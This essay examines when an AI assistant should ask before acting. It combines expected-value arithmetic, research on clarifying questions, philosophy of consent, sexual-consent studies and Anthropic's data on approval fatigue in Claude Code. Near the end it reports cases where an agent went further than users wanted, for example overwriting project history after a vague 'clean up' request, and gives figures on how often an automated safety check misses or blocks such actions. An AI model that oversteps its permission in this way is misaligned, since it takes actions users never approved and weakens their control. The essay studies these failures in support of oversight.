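A little arithmetic gives a first answer. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a particular action. *G* is what the user gains if the assistant takes an action they want, *L* is what they lose if it takes one they don't want, and *c* is what a question costs them in time and attention. Doing nothing counts as zero. The three options then have these expected values:

- acting without asking: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
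- asking first: *pG* − *c*
- doing nothing: 0

The value for asking assumes that the user answers accurately. The assistant then acts only after a yes, so the possible loss disappears, but the user pays for the question whatever the answer is. Asking beats acting when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, and it beats doing nothing when *pG* > *c*. Together, these mean that the assistant should ask when:

*c*/*G* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

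The upper limit does not depend on *G*, because a user who wants the action gets it whether or not the assistant asks first. The helpfulness of an action is therefore no reason to skip the question.

Suppose an assistant can archive an old email with large attachments or delete it permanently, and we score each outcome by its value to the user. Asking a question scores −1. Wrongly archiving the email scores −5, since the user will have to hunt for it, and wrongly deleting it scores −500. If the user does want it gone, deleting it scores 10 and archiving it 9, because archived mail still takes up storage.

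| Action | Loss if unwanted | Leave it alone | Ask | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 5 | *p* below 0.11 | *p* from 0.11 to 0.8 | *p* above 0.8 |
| Delete for good | 500 | *p* below 0.1 | *p* from 0.1 to 0.998 | *p* above 0.998 |

An assistant that is 90% sure that the user wants it done should archive an email without asking, but ask before deleting one. It should delete without asking only if it expects to be wrong less than once in 500 such cases.

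If the assistant can't ask, it should use the threshold from error management theory and act when *p* is above *L*/(*L* + *G*), or about 0.36 for archiving. If it can ask, it doesn't have to guess when *p* is in the middle range. That range narrows as questions become more burdensome. For archiving, it vanishes once the burden of a question exceeds about 3.2, as it might while the user is giving a talk.

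Grouping similar decisions can change whether the assistant should ask. If wrongly deleting one newsletter does 0.5 units of harm, asking does more harm than the worst possible mistake, so the assistant should never ask about a single newsletter. But one question can cover 340 newsletters. If the user wants either all of them gone or none, a wrong guess does 170 units of harm, and the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.4% sure. An assistant that goes through an inbox one message at a time and never adds up the harm could do a lot of damage through deletions that are each too minor to ask about.

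This depends on a good estimate of *p*. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can predict people's permission decisions. They asked 205 people what personal data an imagined assistant could share in various situations, then built a system to predict further answers. Without any history of a person's decisions, the system was right 66.9% of the time, and a history of one to four requests improved that by 10.8%. The full system was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it was most confident.

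At 94.4% accuracy, acting without asking is better only if a mistake would be less than about 18 times as bad for the user as having to answer a question. Wrongly archiving the email is under that limit, but wrongly deleting it is far over. The participants also often granted too much access or too little, so the system may have learned some of their mistakes.

### A calendar assistant from 1999

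Horvitz applied this reasoning to LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start an action.

LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. Its classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

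Horvitz assigned values to doing nothing, asking and acting, both for a user who wanted the service and for one who did not. The expected value of each choice is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. Doing nothing is best at low probabilities, asking in the middle and acting at high ones, and the thresholds are the probabilities at which the best choice changes. The formulas above are the special case in which doing nothing is worth zero and a question burdens the user equally whatever the answer.

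In Horvitz's version, the thresholds vary with the situation. An unwanted pop-up is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut's threshold for acting should be higher. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, which lowers the threshold. Users could also set both thresholds themselves and so decide how much guessing to accept.

LookOut treated silence as a no. If the user ignored its question, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It also did less when its inferences were less certain. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the user the most likely week and left the rest to them.

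Doing less would help with the email too. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the user wants the email gone. Deleting it without asking has an expected value of −15.5, compared with 8.5 for asking about deletion and 8.3 for archiving it without asking. Archiving is nearly as good as asking, and it doesn't interrupt the user. If the penalty for asking were 2 instead of 1, archiving would be the best choice.

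### What a question is worth

LookOut offered one service, so a single probability was enough. A request to a language model can have many meanings, and the assistant has to choose what to ask as well as whether to ask.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best outcome the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more. A question has no value if none of the possible answers would change what the assistant does, even if they would remove a lot of uncertainty.

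REVOIR, a method from September 2026, makes this calculation during a conversation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built it from calls to an ordinary language model, with no extra training. At each turn it goes through four steps:

1. It writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
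2. It drafts one or more possible actions, scores them against every guess, and takes the weighted average as the value of acting now.
3. It drafts several questions and simulates the user's answers to them. After each simulated answer it revises the weights and works out how good its next action would be, then subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now, and otherwise acts.

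Earlier methods mostly assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. In REVOIR, the user may be able to reply with a correction, so the assistant can also learn by acting. The value of acting then includes the expected value of a second attempt, minus the burden of making the correction. If corrections are easy, acting and letting the user correct the result can be better than asking.

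Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions from a set of 2,000, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer total exchanges, including corrections, than every other method in that comparison. Extra reasoning time did not substitute for REVOIR. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned at more than low effort without REVOIR, it asked very few questions, apparently because it spent the extra effort polishing its answer.

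The other test of REVOIR was a simulated kitchen in which the assistant prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for user types in those examples and 56.0% for new user types. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about six percentage points.

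REVOIR outperformed the assistant that always asked only when it had the examples. Without them, it matched that assistant while asking one-eleventh as many questions. Even the best version left more than 40% of preferences unsatisfied. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it may undervalue questions that are useful mainly because they lead to better ones.

M R and colleagues provide some evidence from real users, who, unlike simulated ones, don't answer every question or notice every mistake. They hid some of the details in image descriptions and rewarded an assistant for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In a preregistered study, 76 people used assistants in 456 sessions to reproduce a reference image. With the trained assistant, they came closer to the image, answered fewer questions and spent less time. However, a poor image does little harm, so the study can't show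 how such an assistant would handle a permanent deletion.

The case for acting first and accepting corrections is also weaker than it looks in a simulation. A user can correct a wrong answer on the screen, but may not notice that an email is missing until they need it. If the assistant doesn't report what it did, it should not count on being corrected.

### Many questions and one user

Even if each question is worth asking, the total may be too much. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) give an agent an interruption budget, which caps the number of optional questions in a task. They also score how much attention the questions take. Each question counts as 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. Asking a customer to confirm the only order they have placed is avoidable, since the agent can look it up. Proposing a replacement product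 is worth the interruption because only the customer can approve it. When two conversations had the same number of questions and human judges thought one took more effort, that one had the higher score 75% of the time.

In simulated customer service, agents running on eight language models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session when they had no limit. Budgets of one to three questions reduced the attention required from users by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Most of the questions they skipped had evidently contributed little. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions, per unit of attention, as any other model.

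One alternative method let an agent ask a question only if the expected gain in information exceeded a set threshold. This did not reduce the demand on the user's attention at all, which fits the argument that removing uncertainty is the wrong goal. When agents instead checked each draft question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on attention fell by another 13% with little loss in task score. The same check without that record made the results worse.

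A question budget can be dangerous if it covers permission as well as preferences. In this design, an agent that has used up its questions carries on without asking. That is reasonable if the unasked question was about someone's favourite colour, but not if it was about whether the agent could cancel their order. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that a company's policy requires. A personal assistant's budget would need a similar exemption, and an assistant that had run out of questions should not take any step the user hasn't approved.

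People increasingly run several agents at once, so a question from one delays an answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation with agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search existing records for it, do other work that doesn't depend on it, or ask a person who is available only now and then and answers one question at a time.

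Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let *r* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and *s* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the probability that the next search succeeds is:

*rs*(1 − *s*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *s*)^*k*)

If *r* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. As the chance falls, asking eventually becomes a better option than searching again.

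Wang and colleagues found that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while the person answers. They also proved that no method of ranking questions by looking at each task separately is always optimal, because which question the person should answer first depends on everything else in the queue. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules.

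The burden of a question grows with every other question waiting for the same person, so a developer can't set it once as a fixed number. In the model, all answers are correct and agents know the relevant probabilities, so real savings would probably be smaller.

The model also treats a successful search as being as good as an answer, which is true for facts. An agent that buys supplies can learn the longest acceptable delivery time from old orders without asking the manager. But old orders can show at most that the manager is likely to agree to a new purchase, not that the manager has agreed.

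### When a correct guess is not permission

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil describes a colleague who is away and would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked, but would resent someone borrowing it without asking. Enoch (2017) mentions the case in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* as a difficulty for theories based on what people would agree to. It is also a difficulty for the ask-or-act rule, because if the borrower is certain that the colleague would say yes, then *p* is 1, the expected loss is zero, and asking is a waste of time under the rule. A user could similarly resent an assistant for accepting a dinner invitation without asking them, even one they would have accepted.

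One repair is to add a term *D* for what the user loses by not being asked, even when the guess is right. Asking is then better than acting when (1 − *p*)*L* + *D* > *c*. If *D* is larger than *c*, the assistant should ask no matter how sure it is. This probably accounts for the colleague's annoyance well enough. But it treats being asked as one more preference to weigh against convenience, and some philosophers think there is no permission without some expression of agreement.

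*A Phenomenological Approach to Sexual Consent* (Anderson, 2022) describes the two main positions on what consent is. In attitudinal theories, consent is a state of mind. Heidi Hurd, for example, regards it as a kind of intention, which a person would ideally communicate but need not. In performative theories, consent is an act of communication, so a person who has communicated nothing has not consented, whatever they privately think. Hybrid theories require both the state of mind and its communication.

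Alan Wertheimer argued against the attitudinal view with the example of a woman who leaves her car on the street, hoping someone will steal it so she can claim the insurance. The thief is still guilty, because he had no idea that she was willing. Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* explains that attitudinal theorists respond to such cases by separating whether an act is permissible from whether the person who does it deserves blame. The owner's willingness might make the taking permissible, but the thief deserves blame because he had no good reason to believe she was willing.

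Unlike the thief, an accurate assistant has good reason to believe that its user is willing. If attitudinal theorists are right, it does nothing wrong when it acts on a correct inference. But the user must actually have the attitude. Someone who has forgotten about an email from 2015 has probably formed no intention about it. The assistant can only predict how that person would answer if asked, and a predicted answer is neither an attitude the person holds nor something they have communicated.

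### Dougherty on consent as communication

Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that valid consent always requires public behaviour and that, when the stakes are high, the behaviour must be communication. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, summarises the argument Dougherty first gave in 2015, that a person whose consent is violated should be able to confront the violator and expect them to make up for it. This requires both people to believe the same thing about whether there was consent, and each to believe that the other believes it. Dougherty thinks that only public behaviour can create such a shared belief.

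The argument applies easily to an assistant. Suppose a user complains about an email the assistant deleted. A record of the user approving the deletion gives both sides something to refer to, but a record of the assistant's estimate that approval was 97% likely doesn't, because the user had no part in that estimate.

The dispute also affects how demanding the affirmative consent standard is. Philosophical Disquisitions' *why communication is needed for consent* (2016) explains that the standard only codifies existing moral requirements if consent always requires public communication, but goes beyond them as a precaution if consent is a state of mind.

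Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree with Dougherty that a promise must be communicated but deny that consent must be. They object that his view makes someone who correctly believes a silent partner is willing as guilty as someone who knows a silent partner is unwilling.

Dougherty replies with the case of Sid and Sara, who are shy and inexperienced. Both want to have sex, but neither says so. He accepts that Sid acts impermissibly, since Sara's silence is too ambiguous to count as consent. But he separates whether an act is permissible from how bad it is. Sex against a person's will is much worse than what Sid does, and the law could punish Sid's conduct less heavily or not at all.

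Many people will still hesitate to say that Sid did anything wrong, but the distinction between permissible and bad is useful to developers whichever theory is right. An unrequested action is much less serious if the user turns out to have wanted it than if the user opposed it. It may still be a fault, and developers will miss it if they count only complaints.

Bolinger starts from the purpose of consent, which is to let people deal with each other without the risk of wronging someone by accident. A surgeon could not rule out wronging a patient if her permission to operate depended on the patient's private intention, which she has no way to check. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent is normally enough to give permission, even if the speaker doesn't privately mean it. The signal must be one that people in the community can be expected to understand and can avoid giving without much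 trouble. Telling a flatmate "feel free to borrow my car" meets both conditions. "Tidy my inbox" fails the first as a signal of consent to permanent deletion, because users can't be expected to know that an assistant will take it that way.

Bolinger also rules out relying on a weak signal when a mistake would mostly hurt the other person and a clearer signal is easy to get. This is close to the rule that an assistant should ask when (1 − *p*)*L* exceeds *c*, but she also considers who is responsible for a mistake, which the rule leaves out.

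In her example, a nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and says that he saw the patient sign it, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never agreed. If the doctor operates, she is blameless but has still wronged the patient and owes compensation. If the patient had carelessly given a recognised signal of consent, the patient would share the responsibility. By the same reasoning, a user who types "delete everything from 2018" when they meant 2008 bears part of the loss. If an assistant instead deletes the messages because of a well-founded but mistaken inference, the user bears none of the loss, and the company that runs the assistant should put things right.

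### Enoch on what someone would have agreed to

People sometimes act on consent that nobody gave. Doctors give a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient because she would have agreed to it. Enoch considers two objections to this reasoning. One is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, so hypothetical consent would be as useless as hypothetical water to a thirsty person. The other is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and that desire already seems to justify the transfusion.

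Enoch responds to the second objection by pointing out that the doctor doesn't need to know her reason. The fact that she would have agreed could make the transfusion permissible, whether her reason would have been fear of death, love of life or a sense of duty to her family. He compares her with another unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Both would benefit equally and neither has said anything, yet treating one seems morally different from treating the other.

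A critic could say the patients' deep commitments explain the difference, so hypothetical consent itself still doesn't matter. Enoch thinks the two explanations mostly coincide. To separate them, he imagines a Christian Scientist who would have given in to fear and accepted the blood. He isn't sure what the doctor should do in that case.

Enoch's answer to the first objection rests on two reasons for valuing consent. Non-alienation is a person's interest in not having their life go against their deepest commitments, and sovereignty is their interest in having the last word. At dinner, Enoch's daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him for the sake of his health. This doesn't go against any deep commitment of his, but if he insists and she still refuses, she overrides a decision that is his to make. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation because it reflects what the person cares about,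 but it can't serve sovereignty, which depends on the person's actual decision. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters most in sex, which is why "she would have agreed" is no defence.

The salt example shows that a decision can belong to someone even when little depends on it. But sovereignty doesn't require an assistant to ask about every pinch of salt, and few people would want it to. A user can exercise sovereignty by delegating a set of decisions, for instance by saying "use your judgement about the newsletters". If the assistant then predicts which newsletters the user would want to get rid of, it is carrying out a choice the user actually made.

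An assistant can use prediction to fill in the details of a permission the user has given, but not to create a new one. This seems the best way to reconcile the arithmetic with the philosophy. For example, an assistant asked to tidy an inbox can infer which folder a receipt belongs in, but not that it may accept invitations, however well it knows the user's social life.

Anderson criticises both theories of consent for assuming that people already know what they want and then grant or withhold permission for it, as owners do with property. Permission is a better model for access to an inbox than for access to a body. But she is right that people often discover what they want as they go along, so a user may not know how they feel about a plan until they see the result. This is a good reason for an assistant to show the user its work even when it didn't need to ask.

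### Sorting an assistant's actions

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with AI agents and surveyed another 115 about how they respond to permission prompts. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where the agent was running. They were most reluctant to grant permission for actions that involved sensitive data or privileged access, were destructive, or fell outside the task.

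Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve out of fatigue. In any system that estimates *p* from past approvals, those approvals would wrongly raise the estimate, and the assistant would ask less often because the user had stopped reading the requests.

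The table combines these findings with the ask-or-act rule and the arguments about permission.

| What the assistant should do | When | Example from the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | The request plainly covers the step, and a mistake would cost less than a question | Opening messages and sorting them into folders |
| Infer and report | The request covers the aim but leaves the method open, and the user can easily undo the step | Archiving old newsletters, then showing a list with an undo button |
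| Ask first | The step goes beyond the request, affects other people, or is costly or hard to reverse | Deleting messages for good, or answering an invitation |
| Never act without an explicit instruction | The decision belongs to the user however likely a yes is, and a mistaken yes could do serious harm | Sending money, signing a contract or passing on medical details |

In the first two rows, the decision depends mostly on the estimate of *p*. In the third, the assistant may raise the idea itself, and a short yes is enough. If the user doesn't reply, the assistant should drop the matter, as LookOut did. In the last row, the decision doesn't depend on *p*, and the user has to name the act and its main terms. A quick click on the assistant's own suggestion isn't enough there, because the arithmetic holds only if answers are accurate, and people don't always read what they approve.

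The row an action belongs in can change with the circumstances. If the mail program keeps deleted messages for 30 days and the user knows this, the assistant can infer permission to delete a message and then report the deletion. If the user has said to accept anything from their sister, the assistant can accept her invitations without asking.

The hardest cases arise when the assistant should ask but can't reach the user in time. Suppose the user is on a long flight and their mailbox is about to fill up, after which new messages will bounce. This is usually the closest an assistant comes to the case of the unconscious patient. It has good reason to think the user wants to keep receiving mail, but no reason to think they would give up old messages to do so. It could move some large attachments to the user's own storage, without losing anything, and tell the user when they land.

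## Asking so that the answer means something

The ask-or-act rule assumes that users answer accurately. If a user clicks "approve" without reading, the assistant has interrupted them and still doesn't know what they want. Sexual partners face a similar problem with check-ins, which are explicit questions about whether the other person is willing to start or continue. Many people find it awkward to ask, and some who are asked say yes when they would rather not.

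### Why people avoid asking

Edwards, Rehman and Byers (2022), in *Perceived barriers and rewards to sexual consent communication*, asked 231 American adults about the hardest and most rewarding parts of communicating consent. All were in sexual relationships of a year or less. They were 34 on average, older than the students who take part in most of this research.

Some participants said that repeated questions were awkward or spoiled the spontaneity of sex. Others thought that having to ask suggested distrust, or that partners who need to ask shouldn't be having sex at all. One woman said it felt like a teacher talking to a student. Nearly a quarter mentioned unpleasant feelings of their own, such as embarrassment or anxiety, and 10.8% worried about how their partner would feel. A direct question can also expose a disagreement that two people could have ignored if they had only hinted.

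Participants also named advantages, most often that talking about consent makes expectations clear and prevents misunderstandings. Almost a third mentioned safety from pressure. One person liked explicit questions because "it makes me feel like they care about my experience". Edwards and colleagues asked everyone to name a difficulty, so the percentages reflect which difficulties came to mind, not how often check-ins go badly. Thirteen percent named no difficulty, and most of them said they had never had a bad experience with consent.

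Interview studies have found the same mixture of approval and reluctance. For *UK and Australian University Students' Perceptions of the Nature of Sexual Assault*, Labhardt, Brown and colleagues (2023) interviewed 39 students, who agreed that consent means mutual agreement. But some found it unnatural to ask aloud, whatever the relationship, and treated the absence of a no as consent. Others preferred to speak because it removes ambiguity.

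*When Consent Meets Reality*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes interviews with 35 men aged 18 to 32 recruited at the University of Melbourne. The men supported affirmative consent in principle, but many saw formal verbal consent as a box-ticking exercise that did not necessarily reflect desire. They usually inferred consent from their partner's behaviour, the setting, the timing and how far they trusted each other, and some checked in aloud when these left them unsure. Almost all sought reassurance afterwards that the encounter had been consensual, which is too late to prevent harm. They were speaking to a female interviewer and had reason to present themselves well.

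People are also more explicit when more is at stake. Willis, Jozkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Within-Person Variability of Internal and External Sexual Consent*, cite an earlier survey in which the use of explicit words rose with the intimacy of the act, from 22% for genital touching to 80% for anal sex. People use explicit words when they are unsure or when a mistake would be serious, which roughly matches the ask-or-act rule. An assistant that asks about every newsletter it archives ignores this distinction.

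### What studies of comfort and satisfaction find

People who dislike check-ins often say that asking ruins the mood, while some campaigners say that consent is sexy. Piemonte, Gusakova and colleagues tested this with written erotica. In their first experiment, American adults judged excerpts with and without explicit verbal consent similarly, and if anything found the ones with it sexier. In the second, the researchers wrote their own stories, in which a character either agreed aloud or did not resist, and readers found both versions equally sexy. But Edwards and colleagues point out that the characters worked consent smoothly into the scene, which real people may find harder.

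*The Role Of Sexual Consent In Pleasurable Sex* (Mendelson, 2026) surveyed 849 people about their most recent sexual encounter. Those who had felt safe, aroused and physically responsive reported more pleasure and satisfaction, but communicating consent, whether verbally or nonverbally, made no significant difference. However, the survey covered only consensual encounters, so it left out cases in which a question might have prevented harm. Most participants were also in long-term relationships, where partners already know each other's habits.

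*Validation of French Versions of the Internal and External Sexual Consent Scales* (2026) found that, among 649 French-speaking adults aged 18 to 25, those who actively communicated consent were more satisfied with their sex lives and relationships, as American-style "consent is sexy" campaigns would predict. Passivity and a lack of response were associated with worse outcomes. These correlations don't show that communication caused the satisfaction, because people in happy relationships may find it easier to talk.

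The evidence on comfort is just as mixed. *Developing Valid and Feasible Measures of Sexual Consent for Experience Sampling Methodology* found that people felt safer and more comfortable in encounters where they used more signals of consent. The correlation was 0.46 for explicit signals but 0.63 for implicit ones, so the result supports communication in general more than it supports explicit questions.

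In their study of couples, Willis and colleagues found no significant link between the signals people used and how willing they felt. People did feel safer and more willing when they had correctly recognised whether their partner used explicit words. They identified explicit verbal signals correctly 73% of the time, compared with 55% for spoken hints. But 68% of participants said they had used explicit words, so someone who always guessed that their partner had done so would have been right that often. The advantage of explicit speech in this study is therefore slight.

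Willis and colleagues also found that participants were 5.4 times as likely to report an orgasm if their partner had used explicit verbal signals. They ran this test on only 56 people, and after seeing the other results, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The research offers little evidence that explicit consent spoils sex, and only weak evidence that it makes sex better. Most of these studies measured how people signalled their own willingness, not whether anyone had asked them, so the effect of being asked remains uncertain.

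### When a yes is worth little

Even a clear answer can mislead. In *Unwanted Consensual Sex Among College Students*, about half of the students said they had at some point consented to sex they did not want, and 8% said they did so often. Some may still have been willing, since people can be willing to do something they don't want. Others may have agreed because refusing was hard.

About 17% of participants in Edwards and colleagues' study named refusing a partner's advance as a difficulty, while only 5.6% named being refused. Women named refusing more often than men did. Some participants feared hurting their partner's feelings, and others feared anger or violence. One had meant to be firm and "ended up accepting something" they didn't really want. A person who asks may therefore not realise how much harder it is to refuse than to be refused.

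Repeating the question makes this worse. In *I Wouldn't Believe Her at First*, Oware, De Angeles and colleagues (2023) spoke to young people in Nairobi who had taken a school course on preventing sexual assault. The young men said they respected refusals, but some described accepting a no only after testing it. One said he would ask three more times to confirm that a young woman meant no. Young women described eventually saying yes to make a man stop pestering them.

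An assistant can put a user in a similar position without intending to pressure them. If a user refuses to let it delete old newsletters, it might then propose deleting only those from before 2020, and then only those from shops. By the third request, the user may approve just to be done with the inbox. That approval is better evidence of impatience than of willingness to lose the messages.

### Consent through an app

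Some developers have tried to make sexual consent clearer with apps that let two people record their agreement shortly before sex. Zytko and Furlo report that the main criticism of these apps is that many offer no way to withdraw that agreement. The record might later persuade someone that both people consented, even if one of them changed their mind a minute after agreeing.

Dating apps have affected consent in ways their designers did not intend. Some users have inferred willingness to have sex from emojis and profile pictures, then made advances in person without checking. Others, especially LGBTQ+ people, have tried to use the apps to discuss sex and consent openly before meeting, often without success.

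Zytko and Furlo asked 17 women and LGBTQ+ people in the United States to imagine better technology for sexual consent. Participants wanted it to raise the subject well before sex and keep the conversation going, so that neither partner was solely responsible for starting it. They also wanted it to confirm that both people were comfortable discussing sex before it started the conversation. Some imagined devices that could detect unspoken discomfort. Their ideas ranged from mobile games to augmented-reality glasses, but they still saw spoken consent during sex as the goal.

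These are design ideas, and they don't show that the tools would prevent unwanted sex. But they point to a weakness that consent apps share with permission prompts. Both ask at the last moment, when people are keen to continue, and store the answer as proof. An assistant's log can show that a user clicked "approve" on a deletion, but not that the user understood what they would lose.

### Approval fatigue in a coding agent

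The strongest evidence about frequent questions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It also described the approval fatigue that the prompts caused, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

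Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate for prompts at 97%. That alone doesn't prove users are careless, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are safe, and a developer who read every prompt might still approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. They probably read plans more carefully, though a plan also contains more to disagree with, and people expect to revise it.

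Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not that it was measuring how they handled permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic reports how often the check and the testers disagreed, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

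| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would still have got past both. People as inattentive as these testers are a poor backup for an automated check.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

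The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and might have been more careful with their own files. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and these testers still missed most of the commands. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, and it chose the commands and the setting.

The experiment also can't show how often the check blocks harmless actions, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. A faster, stricter first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% when used alone, but it missed fewer dangerous actions. People face the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases when they judge sexual interest.

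Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each action was and how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This gap is consistent with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence that the check caused the improvement, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work.

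This evidence doesn't show that a model judges better than an attentive person. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the check missed about nine (17%). Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

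In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" proposed code changes, and the check might count this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The check's instructions are close to an affirmative standard, since they treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Even so, the check sometimes accepted a vague request as a specific yes, just as an assistant might take "tidy my inbox" as permission to delete emails.

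### Correcting the rule for inattention

Suppose that the user notices and stops only a share *d* of the actions they don't want. As before, *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, *G* the gain if they do, *L* the loss if they don't, and *c* the burden of the question. If the user approves every action they do want, the value of asking becomes:

*pG* − (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

The middle term is the expected loss from unwanted actions that the user approves by mistake. Acting without asking is still worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, so asking is better than acting only when:

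*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

If the user catches everything, *d* is 1 and this is the original rule. If *d* is 0.136, as in Anthropic's experiment, and asking a question counts as a loss of 1 unit, asking can be better than acting only if the possible loss is more than about 7.4. Wrongly archiving an email is a loss of 5, so a prompt about archiving does more harm than good even if the assistant is almost certain to be wrong. In that case, it should leave the email alone.

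Wrongly deleting an email loses 500. With an inattentive user, asking is then better than deleting without asking as long as *p* is below about 0.985, compared with 0.998 for an attentive user. Inattention changes this threshold only slightly, but it matters most when asking is compared with doing nothing.

The last column of this table gives the value of asking about a permanent deletion when the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants it. Deleting the email is worth 10 if the user wants it gone. Doing nothing is worth 0, and deleting without asking is worth −41.

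| Share of unwanted actions the user stops (*d*) | Smallest loss that could justify asking instead of acting | Asking beats deleting without asking when *p* is below | Value of asking when *p* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.998 | 8 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 5.9 | 0.988 | −33.5 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7.4 | 0.985 | −35.2 |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 20 | 0.96 | −39.5 |

If the user answers like the average tester, asking is slightly better than deleting without permission but far worse than leaving the email alone. The user would have to catch at least 84% of unwanted deletions for asking to be better than leaving the email alone. Asking is the best of the three options for someone who catches 13.6% only when *p* is between about 0.980 and 0.985, and it is never the best option for someone who catches 5%.

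Since people ignore prompts, a developer applying the corrected rule could reasonably let the assistant archive email without asking, but letting it permanently delete email without asking would be disastrous. If a mistake would be serious and the user probably isn't reading the prompts, the assistant should choose a safer action. Archiving the same email without asking is worth 7.6 when *p* is 0.9, almost as much as asking an attentive user about deletion.

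Frequent questions may also make users less likely to catch mistakes when an important question comes up. Suppose an assistant asks 50 trivial questions before the one about deletion, and the user then catches 5% of mistakes instead of 17%. At a *p* of 0.9, the value of the deletion question falls by 6 units. A developer who judges each prompt separately will miss this loss, because it appears only when something more serious comes up.

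The numbers are illustrative. A person might notice a threat to their own mail more readily than a tester notices a dangerous command in someone else's project. Because *d* will also vary with the wording of the prompt, developers can improve it.

### Writing questions that people will read

Under the corrected rule, an assistant can make its questions more useful by asking fewer of them and by making each answer more accurate. It can skip questions about steps that are within the request and easy to undo, and report those steps afterwards. An automated check can stop some dangerous actions without the user's attention, but it can't consent on the user's behalf. If the check finds that a serious step goes beyond the request, the assistant should choose a safer step or ask.

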